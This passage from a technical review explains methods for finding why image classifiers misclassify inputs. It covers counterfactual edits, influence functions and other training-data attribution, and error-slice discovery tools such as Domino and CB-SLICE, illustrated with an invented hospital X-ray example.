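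### Corrections that miss the cause

More than one change can correct an error. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" if its score is above 2. A sharp picture of a dog scores 4, blur subtracts 3, and snow adds 3. A blurred picture without snow scores 1, so the network gets it wrong. Removing the blur raises the score to 4, but so does leaving the blur and adding snow. The blur caused the error, and adding snow only compensates for it, but CCE's objective has no term for that difference. Which change it favors depends on the penalties and on how blurred or snowy the example images were.

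Some changes would correct an error without explaining it. Making a picture more like a dog will usually help a network recognise a dog, whatever caused the error. When Abid and colleagues looked at only the first two suggestions, the planted snow was sometimes missing because "muzzle" and "dog" ranked above it. This is one reason they counted the top three.

An edited representation may also not correspond to any possible photograph. The limits keep each concept within its normal range, but they don't ensure that the combination could occur. The deletion tests had a similar problem with blacked-out images. Editing the image itself is a stricter test because the edited image can be run through the whole network.

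### Changing the picture itself

The smallest change that makes a network label an image correctly is often invisible. Networks are sensitive to certain patterns of tiny changes across many pixels, and an image altered this way is called an adversarial example. It proves that the network's decision can change, but a viewer can't see from it what caused the error.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compared such minimal edits with the ones people make. The study used 50 handwritten digits and 30 simple drawings that a network had misclassified. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits and five edited the drawings, trying to get the network to label each image correctly. They knew both the network's label and the right one. The study also ran four counterfactual methods on the same images.

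On the digits, people made larger changes than three of the four methods, even when told to change as little as possible. The fourth method, Revise, which redraws the image with a generative model, made changes about as large as people's but failed to produce any explanation for many of the drawings. When the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that produced an answer changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly. The network's confidence, averaged over repeated runs with random parts switched off, was 0.94 for the digits edited by people and at most 0.66 for those edited by any of the four methods.

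Delaney and colleagues call the human edits the ground truth. These edits are good evidence of what people consider a sensible explanation, but the participants knew nothing about how the network worked. They drew what a helicopter should have, and a clear enough helicopter will correct the label whether the cause was a missing rotor, a faint line or the drawing's position on the page. An edit that changes everything therefore doesn't isolate the cause of the error, while a minimal edit may isolate a pattern of pixels that nobody can name.

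A more recent method shows the whole path from a small edit to a large one. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, treat the boundary between two classes as a mirror inside the network. Let $z$ be the image's representation just before the final layer. If the network's scores for the right and the wrong class differ by $v \cdot z + a$, the path is

$$z(k) = z - 2k\,\frac{v \cdot z + a}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

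As $k$ rises from 0 to 1, the point moves straight towards the boundary, reaches it at $k = 0.5$ and ends at the mirror image of its starting position. If the correct class's score starts 3 below the wrong class's, the two scores are equal at the boundary, and the correct class's score ends 3 above. A second network is trained to turn each point on the path into a picture, and the pictures form an animation.

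Chowdhury and colleagues describe two errors. In the first, the network read a 4 as a 9. Its confidence in the right answer rose sharply when $k$ was close to 0.8, as the top of the digit bent upwards. In the second, it mistook a checked coat for a shirt, and the animation removed the checks. Many shirts in that dataset are checked, so the pattern could plausibly have caused the mistake. Adding checks to coats that the network recognised would show whether they cause this mistake more generally.

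The method reduces the problem of invisible edits but doesn't eliminate it. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the second network to keep its pictures close to the original, it made invisible changes that flipped the label, so they switched to a training goal that also compares the pictures with real examples of the target class. They also blurred the finished pictures slightly, on the theory that blur destroys adversarial patterns. On the clothing images, 99 per cent of the pictures made just past the boundary kept their new label, but the paper describes two of the three such pictures it shows as adversarial. The automatic check evidently misses some edits that a viewer would reject.

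### When nobody knows the right answer

CCE and the image-editing methods all need the true label as a target. Developers have this label when they examine test-set errors, but a hospital usually doesn't have it for a new patient. Finding a counterfactual doesn't show that a prediction is wrong, because correct predictions have counterfactuals too. In the invented ward example, removing the marker would also change the ill patient's correct diagnosis to "healthy".

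One option is to flag doubtful predictions first. In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues describe SafetyCage, a framework that rates individual predictions as trustworthy or not when the true labels are unknown. But a flag doesn't supply the right label. With 114 skin conditions, flagging a diagnosis as doubtful would still leave 113 possible targets.

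Another option is to explain why the network favoured the label it gave. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, do this with FaithTrace, a method that expresses the explanation as a phrase. It doesn't need a hand-built concept bank, because two language models, one of which also sees the image, propose 130 phrases for each prediction. FaithTrace then uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to find the direction $\hat v$ in the classifier's own representation $z$ that brings the image closer to each phrase. The phrase's influence on the predicted class $c$ is

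$$\nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat v$$

where $g_c$ is the network's score for that class. This measures how fast the score rises as the representation moves towards the phrase, and FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest values.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. On ResNet-50, a standard network, its top three phrases had an average influence of 0.069, compared with 0.035 for the best earlier method and −0.027 for phrases picked at random from the same lists. Only 0.7 per cent of FaithTrace's phrases pointed away from the predicted class, compared with 18 per cent for the earlier method.

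FaithTrace was almost certain to win this comparison because it selects the phrases with the highest influence, and the test measures that influence. A second test wasn't independent either, because it moved the representation further along the same directions. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about this circularity. None of the errors had a planted cause that could have served as an outside check.

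Yamauchi and colleagues discuss a jay that a network had labelled as a little blue heron, for which FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Because most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands, Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the background. That may be right, but a high influence only means that making the image more wetland-like would raise the heron score. FaithTrace could return the same concept for a jay in a dry forest, because it has no equivalent of CCE's limits to check whether a concept is already present. To test the explanation, someone would have to replace the jay's background and see whether the network still labelled it as a heron.

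## Can an error be traced to the training data?

Yamauchi and colleagues used the training set only to support their explanation of the misclassified jay. Training-data attribution starts with the training set and tries to find the examples whose removal or relabelling would have prevented an error. Such examples closely fit the definition of a root cause. The method might also expose wrong labels, which barely changed the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

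The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model, check whether the error disappears, and repeat this for every other example. For the invented hospital's 10,000 X-rays, that means 10,000 training runs. This method can also miss causes that act together. Suppose a faulty script labels five photographs of cars as animals, and the classifier then mistakes another car for an animal. Correcting one of the five labels may not fix the error, because the other four are enough to cause it.

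### Psi and the probability of sufficiency

Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, use the mislabelled cars to motivate Psi, an early tool that searches for wrong labels automatically. Psi scores each training label by its probability of sufficiency, a measure from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. If $Y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $y_i$ is the value it has in the actual training set, the score is

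$$PS_i = P\big(\text{error when } Y_i \text{ is set to } y_i \;\big|\; \text{no error and } Y_i \neq y_i\big)$$

The score for label $i$ is based on alternative versions of the training set, in which some labels are different. It uses only the versions where label $i$ differs from its actual value and the classifier gets the test input right. The score is the probability that changing label $i$ back to its actual value in those versions makes the error return.

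Suppose a simple classifier copies the majority label of the three most similar training images, and all three wrongly say "pneumonia". Correcting one label wouldn't fix the error, because the other two would still be wrong. Now suppose that each label has an independent 10 per cent chance of being "healthy" in an imagined version of the training data. If the first label is "healthy" and the prediction is right, at least one of the other two must also be "healthy". In 18 out of 19 such cases, only one of them is, so changing the first label back to "pneumonia" brings back the error. Each of the three labels therefore scores about 0.95, while a label that the classifier doesn't use for this patient scores 0.

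Psi makes three approximations to avoid retraining the model for every version. It mostly samples versions with only a few labels changed from the actual training set, uses each version to score all of its changed labels, and predicts the effect of the changes from a single real training run. For logistic regression, which classifies inputs by a weighted sum of their features, Psi assumes different labels would barely affect the training examples' scores just before the last step of training. The final weights are then a sum over the labels. For boosted decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, it assumes the questions stay the same.

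Chakarov and colleagues planted false labels in 10 per cent of 2,000 film reviews and 4,000 census records. They marked all reviews containing a certain word as negative, and everyone in a certain demographic group as having a high income. They ran Psi on the resulting errors and, without inspecting them, flipped the labels it ranked highest, then retrained. The table gives Psi's accuracy in finding the false labels and the error rates on separate data, all in per cent.

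| Data and classifier | Psi's accuracy | Error, original labels | Error, false labels | Error after Psi's flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, logistic regression | 58 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Reviews, decision trees | 100 | 18 | 26 | 21 |
| Income, logistic regression | 70 | 19 | 25 | 23 |
| Income, decision trees | 100 | 18 | 24 | 19 |

Picking labels at random would give an accuracy of 10 per cent, so Psi clearly found the planted cause. Psi's flips undid between a third and five-sixths of the damage. The paper uses "accuracy" in one place to mean the share of Psi's suggestions that were false labels, and in another to mean the share of false labels that Psi found. Either way, the trees' error rates stayed above their original level, so Psi probably missed some false labels or flipped some correct ones.

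Randomly placed false labels were harder to find. With logistic regression, Psi's accuracy was 93 per cent on two cleanly separated clusters of artificial data but 11 per cent on another artificial dataset. On the second dataset, logistic regression was already wrong 47 per cent of the time, and the false labels had caused few new errors to trace.

The test was also easier than real use because Psi received only errors that the false labels had introduced. Psi can attribute errors only to labels, so it would rank suspicious labels even if the real cause were a type of image missing from the training set.

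### Influence functions

Psi's shortcuts apply to only two kinds of classifier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) presents a more general method, adapted from statistics, that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

Training aims for parameters at which the average loss is at a minimum, so its slope there is zero. Giving the training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ adds a slope of $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z)$, and the parameters have to shift until the slope of the average loss cancels it. The size of the shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures this curvature, and the shift is approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$,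 so the loss on a test input changes by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

A negative value means that the model would do better on the test input without the example.

Suppose a classifier gives each X-ray the score $\theta x$, where $x$ measures how much hazier the lung looks than a typical one, and returns "pneumonia" if the score is positive. The label $y$ is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$. One of the five training patients has severe pneumonia but is mislabeled "healthy". Training gives $\theta = -0.1$, so an ill new patient with $x = 1$ gets a score of −0.1 and the wrong diagnosis. The table shows how removing each training patient would change the loss for the new patient.

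| Training patient | $x$ | Label | Estimated change | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ill patients (each) | 1 | Ill | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Healthy, clear lung | −1 | Healthy | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Healthy, harmless shadow | 1 | Healthy | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Ill, wrongly labelled | 4 | Healthy | −0.13 | −0.48 |

The estimates correctly rank the mislabelled patient as the most harmful. Removing her and retraining raises $\theta$ to 0.5, which corrects the diagnosis. The estimate for her is much too small, because removing such an unusual example is not a small change. The healthy patient with the shadow also counts as harmful although his label is correct, because the formula does not depend on whether a label is correct.

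Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining for misclassified handwritten digits. The two matched closely for logistic regression trained on 55,000 images. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

Influence can also help find wrong labels without starting from a particular error. In one experiment, researchers flipped the spam or non-spam label on 10 per cent of 4,147 emails, then ranked each email by how much removing it would change the loss on that same email. They simulated a person checking labels from the top of the list. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting from the emails with the highest loss or checking at random. A person would still have to decide which labels are wrong.

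### Deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining in networks of increasing size. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation in ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 top-ranked training images, so the exact values are uncertain, but the decline from small to large networks on the digits is substantial.

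Training settings also affect the correlation. In a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both of the test images they tried, but retraining may not be a reliable standard for comparison. When they trained the network for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. The low correlations could therefore come from poor estimates, a noisy comparison or both. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of training images instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also examined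 the validation procedures, because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

The ranking can also depend on tiny details of the test image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives a mathematical argument that influence scores are more sensitive to small changes in inputs with more dimensions.

### Learning from many training runs

Later methods measure influence by removing many examples at once. *Datamodels* (2022) trains networks on random subsets of the data, then fits one weight per training example so that the sum of the weights in a subset predicts the output for a given test input. On new subsets of CIFAR-10, the predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset. The weights come from actual retraining, so they need no assumptions about curvature, but an accurate fit may require training tens or even hundreds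 of thousands of networks.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approximation that needs less computation. It replaces the network with a linear model around its trained weights, representing each training example by a gradient. It shortens these gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves the relationships between them, and applies an established influence formula for logistic regression. It then averages the resulting scores over several networks trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

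To test such scores, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They added up the scores of the examples in each half and checked how closely the ranking of these sums matched the ranking of the networks' average outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, while the older influence estimates did significantly worse.

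This is a strong test of how well the scores predict the effects of changing the training data, but it uses random halves of it. A diagnosis needs a narrower prediction, such as whether removing the ten top-ranked images would correct a particular error. Some errors also can't be traced to the data by any method because, as Park and colleagues note, the data can't explain differences that come from random choices in training.

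### Language models

Tracing an error to the training data is harder for large language models because retraining them repeatedly costs too much and their training sets are enormous. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) evaluates attribution methods on three tasks: selecting useful training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all three, simpler baselines were competitive in some respects, and the results depended on how each task's evaluation was designed.

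*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the most influential training data as an open problem. Its method reverses the usual calculation by adjusting the model to make a generated text more likely, and separately less likely, then measuring how the loss on each training example changes. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, but these results do not show that a repair based on the resulting ranking of examples would remove an error.

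The choice of method can also affect the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever type supports the claim they want to make. Software that uses only one type could trace an error to training examples that another type would not identify.

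### What a ranked list leaves out

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show what the top examples have in common or whether anything is wrong with them. Koh and Liang's study of hospital readmissions shows why this matters. Their training data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients, of whom only 24 were children under ten, and three of these children had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. A model trained on the altered data misclassified many children in the test set.

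For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's weights were much less informative, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. A second calculation showed that this feature contributed significantly to the four children's influence, so software could also flag age as a possible factor.

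But the records of all four children were correct. The planted cause was the absence of the other 20, and an attribution method can't rank examples that aren't in the training set. Someone has to notice that the top examples are all children and suspect there are too few of them. In the invented hospital, the most harmful examples for the healthy patient would probably be X-rays of ward patients who did have pneumonia, and a reader would still have to notice the "P".

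Inspecting the training examples may not reveal the cause either. In another experiment, Koh and Liang made a change too small to see to one correctly labeled training image, then retrained the top layer of a network that separates dogs from fish. By choosing the image and the change for each test image, they changed the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly.

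People seem to fill these gaps with what they already believe. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, none of whom had heard of training-data attribution. They then surveyed 31 people with experience in developing models. Each participant saw one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, and could use a tool to rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight.

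Participants chose removal 38 per cent of the time, extra weight 39 per cent and new labels 23 per cent, with no statistically significant preference. Their written answers suggest this was because they usually had a hypothesis about the error, which determined the repair they wanted. Those who suspected that the training images weren't diverse enough, for example, often proposed collecting more. Participants agreed more on the number of examples. They asked for ten, the maximum, 64 per cent of the time, and nobody asked for just one.

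The sample was small, the tool was a mock-up, and the researchers linked hypotheses to repairs by coding free-text answers. Still, the study suggests that the ranking alone did not determine the diagnosis. Some participants instead tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most, which a program could also do.

### Repairs that need no interpretation

For example, a program can flip the labels that Psi flags as suspicious, retrain the model and measure its error on separate data. Nobody has to notice that the suspicious reviews share a word. The program can also decide when to stop flipping labels. In one of Chakarov and colleagues' tests, the error fell as they flipped labels from the highest score down, then rose once the scores dropped below about 0.28. Flipping the same number of labels at random would be a useful control.

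This works best when the labels are wrong and only two are possible. With 114 skin conditions, a program would also have to find the correct label. Removing examples avoids that problem, but it can discard good data. In the readmission study, removing the three readmitted children would probably have corrected many of the errors and passed a retraining check. The model would then have treated children as unlikely to return to hospital based on a single child, and nobody would have learned that 20 records were missing.

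The result of the check also depends on the test data. If the invented hospital tested the removal of the ward X-rays on images collected the same way as its training set, the repair would look harmful, because the model would lose an excellent predictor of illness. The benefit would appear only if the test images included healthy patients from the ward.

Using several errors at once can make the search more reliable. When Chakarov and colleagues added 18 more misclassified reviews to the search on the film reviews, the share of Psi's suggestions that were false labels rose from 45 to 54 per cent. They already knew that the planted labels had caused these errors. Outside an experiment, a person or a program first has to work out which errors share a cause. Some participants in Nguyen and colleagues' survey also wanted to examine similar errors together.

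## Can related errors be found and described automatically?

Errors with the same cause often share a visible property. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a property, such as photographs taken in snow, and on which the model errs unusually often. A common rule is that the group's error rate must exceed the overall rate by a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

A slice can narrow down the possible causes more than a single error can. The healthy patient on the invented ward had a "P" on her X-ray, a harmless shadow and a certain age, and any of these could explain her misdiagnosis, as could chance events in training. Suppose the hospital finds that the classifier misdiagnoses 40 of 50 healthy people on the ward but only 30 of 3,000 healthy outpatients. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, and neither can shadows if they are equally common in both groups,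 so the cause must be related to the ward. This comparison requires data on the patients the classifier diagnosed correctly, which clustering the errors' heatmaps leaves out. It still doesn't show whether the "P" or the scanner's grain caused the errors.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes three common causes of error slices, which are groups of similar examples on which a model makes many errors. The training data may contain too few examples of the group, a correlation that the model relies on may not hold for the group, or the group's training labels may be unusually unreliable. Each cause needs a different repair, and a high error rate alone doesn't show which one applies.

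Finding slices is fairly easy when every input is tagged with its properties, because a program can compute the error rate for each property. Most photographs have no such tags, so slice discovery methods use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for its inputs. Similar images usually have similar embeddings.

### From clusters to descriptions

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately. In the invented hospital, this might split the healthy patients into ward and outpatient clusters, and a program could then compare the clusters' error rates.

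*The Spotlight* (2021) describes a more direct search for errors. The method moves a round region through the space of embeddings until the average loss inside is as high as possible. The region needs a minimum size, because otherwise it could shrink to a single bad error. Eyuboglu and colleagues set this minimum at 2 per cent of the data in their tests. According to the paper, the method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that a model has none.

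Both methods leave a person to work out what the images have in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, also produces a description. It first embeds the images with CLIP, the model that places images and text in a shared space, or with a similar model trained on medical data and doctors' reports.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $k$ slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a typical region of embeddings, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. Domino looks for the slices that maximise

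$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The program calculates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, then uses those probabilities to recalculate what each slice looks like. It repeats both steps until the slices settle.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the errors matter compared with the images' appearance. Suppose slices A and B are equally large and consist of healthy patients, and the classifier returns "pneumonia" for 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. One misdiagnosed patient's X-ray looks 100 times more typical of B, but her wrong diagnosis is 9 times more common in A. If $\gamma$ is 1, she goes into B because 100 is greater than 9. If $\gamma$ is 10, the default, the 9 becomes $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, and she goes into A.

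To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. For a slice of birds in front of the sky, this should remove most of what is typical of birds and leave the sky. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase.

### How often Domino was right

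Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a known slice. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a subgroup rare, correlating a property with the label or adding false labels, and they kept only cases where the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice. Domino found 36 per cent of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

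The mixture model did best on rare subgroups and false labels. For these two kinds of slice in photographs, an average of 64 per cent of its ten highest-ranked images belonged to the true slice, about twice the figure for GEORGE with the same embeddings. For correlations, a much simpler method did best, which only sorted the images by their true and predicted labels. This is probably because a shortcut causes most of the errors of a given kind, so a list of those errors is already close to the slice. In the invented hospital, a list of healthy patients diagnosed with pneumonia would contain mostly ward patients, but it would not include any reference to the ward.

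Domino's highest-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 per cent of photographic cases with rare subgroups, 41 per cent of those with correlations and 39 per cent of those with false labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases about half the time. These are impressive results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but a program that used the first phrase to collect new training data would usually have the wrong name.

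### Tying the description to the model

Domino takes only predictions from the classifier. CLIP supplies both the embeddings and the words, so the description reflects what is distinctive about the images in CLIP's embeddings. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that such descriptions are detached from the model under study and may add biases from the other model, such as CLIP. In the invented ward, for example, a description of the X-rays might mention wires or pillows that the classifier ignores.

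Their alternative requires a concept bottleneck model, which makes each prediction in two stages. A concept encoder estimates the probability that each named concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size" or "black bill", is present. A label predictor then chooses the class from the concepts alone. Konforti and colleagues give the predictor only a yes or no for each concept, so that it can't use extra information from the exact probabilities. Anyone can overrule the encoder on one concept and see how the label changes.

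Their method, CB-SLICE, first looks for concepts that strongly affect the predictions on misclassified images. Let $\hat c_i$ be the encoder's probability for concept $i$ and $\hat y$ the predicted class probabilities. The score is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the prediction with the concept set to absent, $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ is the prediction with it set to present, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

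Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7 for a small land bird, and the label predictor returns "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9. Setting the concept to present doesn't change the prediction, because the predictor's input already marks it as present. Setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.2, a difference of 1.36 by this measure. The encoder gives absence a probability of 0.3, so the score is 0.3 × 1.36, or 0.41.

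If the encoder had given the wrong size a probability of 99 per cent, the score would be only 0.014, although correcting the size would change the label just as much. A concept that the encoder predicts wrongly with high confidence can therefore rank below one that it predicts with low confidence. The score also doesn't use the true label, so it measures whether a concept changes the prediction, not whether the change corrects it.

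CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by their predicted probabilities for the selected concepts. It converts each probability into a logit, $\ln\big(\hat c_i/(1-\hat c_i)\big)$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fits a mixture model similar to Domino's. Two additional training goals reward clusters whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. A cluster might therefore contain small birds that the encoder misclassified as medium-sized.

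To choose keywords for a cluster, the program overrides the predicted value of one concept at a time and measures how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest effects become the keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted. This intervention shows which concepts define the cluster. A direct test of whether a concept caused an error would set the concept to its true value and check whether the label becomes correct, which is easy to do with a bottleneck model.

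Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the clusters so that a person can look at the most informative ones first. The score for cluster $j$ is

$$SI_j = \frac{\rho_j}{2}\left(M_j + \frac{1+C_j}{2}\right)$$

$M_j$ is 1 if all the errors have the same wrong label and 0 if they are spread evenly over all labels. $C_j$ is the average cosine similarity between the images' logits and the cluster's centre, and $\rho_j$ lowers the score of very small clusters. A large cluster with a single wrong label and a similarity of 0.6 scores about 0.9. The ranking doesn't use the group's error rate, because CB-SLICE analyses only errors, so someone still has to check that the model does worse on this group than on others.

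### What the benchmarks show

Konforti and colleagues used four datasets with known error slices. In Waterbirds, for example, most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so the slices are the birds on the wrong background. The others contain faces, pets and pairs of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of each method's ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the true slice, averaged over the slices. Konforti and colleagues trained the two stages of the bottleneck models one after the other, and all the methods diagnosed these same models. The HiBug2 method searches through combinations of properties.

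| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Faces | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Digit pairs | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE was clearly best on faces and digits and about equal to GEORGE on cats and dogs. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage comes from clustering only the errors. In Waterbirds, the two slices make up about 5 per cent of the validation images but, judging by the model's accuracy on each group, about 44 per cent of its errors. A list of all the misclassified land birds would be about 90 per cent birds on water, and a list of all the misclassified waterbirds would be about 27 per cent birds on land, for an average near 0.6. The benchmark doesn't include this baseline, which had beaten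 Domino on correlations in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests.

The keywords are more informative than this list. In one Waterbirds cluster, CB-SLICE attributed errors on land birds mainly to the wrongly predicted concept "medium size". About 94 per cent of the birds labelled as medium-sized are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the label predictor towards "waterbird". The model still classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly, so Konforti and colleagues conclude that the background alone doesn't explain the errors.

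That conclusion doesn't explain why the encoder got the size wrong. Medium-sized birds usually appear on water in the training set, so the encoder may have inferred the size from the water. The background would then be the root cause, and the size mistake would be an intermediate error. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so someone could test this by pasting the same birds onto land backgrounds and checking whether the size prediction changes.

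The keywords can also distinguish two kinds of failure that need different repairs. In one cluster of digit pairs, the encoder misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so the training set needs more varied 3s. In another, the encoder read both 1s correctly, but the label predictor gave the wrong sum. Ninety per cent of the training images with two 1s were red and the images in this cluster weren't, so the repair would be to add pairs of 1s in other colours.

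### What the bottleneck costs

CB-SLICE can describe a failure only with concepts that have already been listed and labelled. The Waterbirds model used 112 concepts for the birds and four for the backgrounds, including those that defined the known slices, and the digit model had a concept for red. These tests therefore didn't show what happens when the real cause is missing from the list. Abid and colleagues' concept-based method returned misleading suggestions in that situation. Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts for the cats and dogs, so their own objection to relying on a separate model also applies there.

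CB-SLICE requires a bottleneck model, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to diagnose an existing classifier, because a bottleneck model trained on the same data may make different errors. For waterbirds on land, an ordinary network was 75 per cent accurate and the bottleneck model in the table was 48 per cent accurate. For dogs indoors, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Many of the errors CB-SLICE explained were therefore ones the ordinary network didn't make.

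Konforti and colleagues suggest using a bottleneck model as a dedicated tool for debugging datasets. This seems reasonable because the bottleneck model and the original classifier can learn the same defect from the data, but the invented hospital would still have to test its original classifier on images with the "P" painted out. Developers can also build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, although the explanation would then apply to the combined model.

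### Errors within an image

A description of a whole image is too coarse for some tasks. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and a segmentation model marks the object's exact pixels. Either can identify nine bicycles correctly and miss the tenth because a person is standing in front of it.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes descriptions first and then looks for matching errors, reversing the usual order. A large language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", using general knowledge and captions of sample images. A vision-language model then answers yes or no to whether each object or error region fits the condition, and its relative preference for "yes" becomes a matching score between 0 and 1. The program accepts a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

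Zhang and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark for this task from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 error slices each for detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For detection, an average of 73 per cent of GH-ESD's ten highest-ranked regions belonged to the true slice, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2. GH-ESD did better on objects the detector missed (79 per cent) than on objects it reported that weren't there (64 per cent).

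The average for segmentation was about 81 per cent, with no other method for comparison. GH-ESD found nothing correct for one slice, surfboards on land. The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the right answers for everything outside the defined slices.

Most of GH-ESD's success in detection came from general knowledge. Conditions drawn from general knowledge alone reached 62 per cent, while those drawn from the captions alone reached 21 per cent. This suggests the method is good at checking for familiar difficulties, such as darkness or objects that hide one another. It might have more trouble finding a dataset's own peculiarities, such as a letter in the corner of an X-ray.

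Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair a detector by retraining it with more weight on images where a person partly hid a bicycle. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. This difference is weaker support for the diagnosis than it appears, because the targeted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, which made its training steps larger. A fairer control would have used the same rate and given the extra weight to a random group of images.

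### Bad groups by chance

A program that searches through enough groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors are random. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a random 10 per cent of images, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 images. The average group contains two errors, but about 11 groups will contain six or more. Each of these has an error rate of at least 30 per cent, three times the average, and a person who looks at its images may well find something they share.

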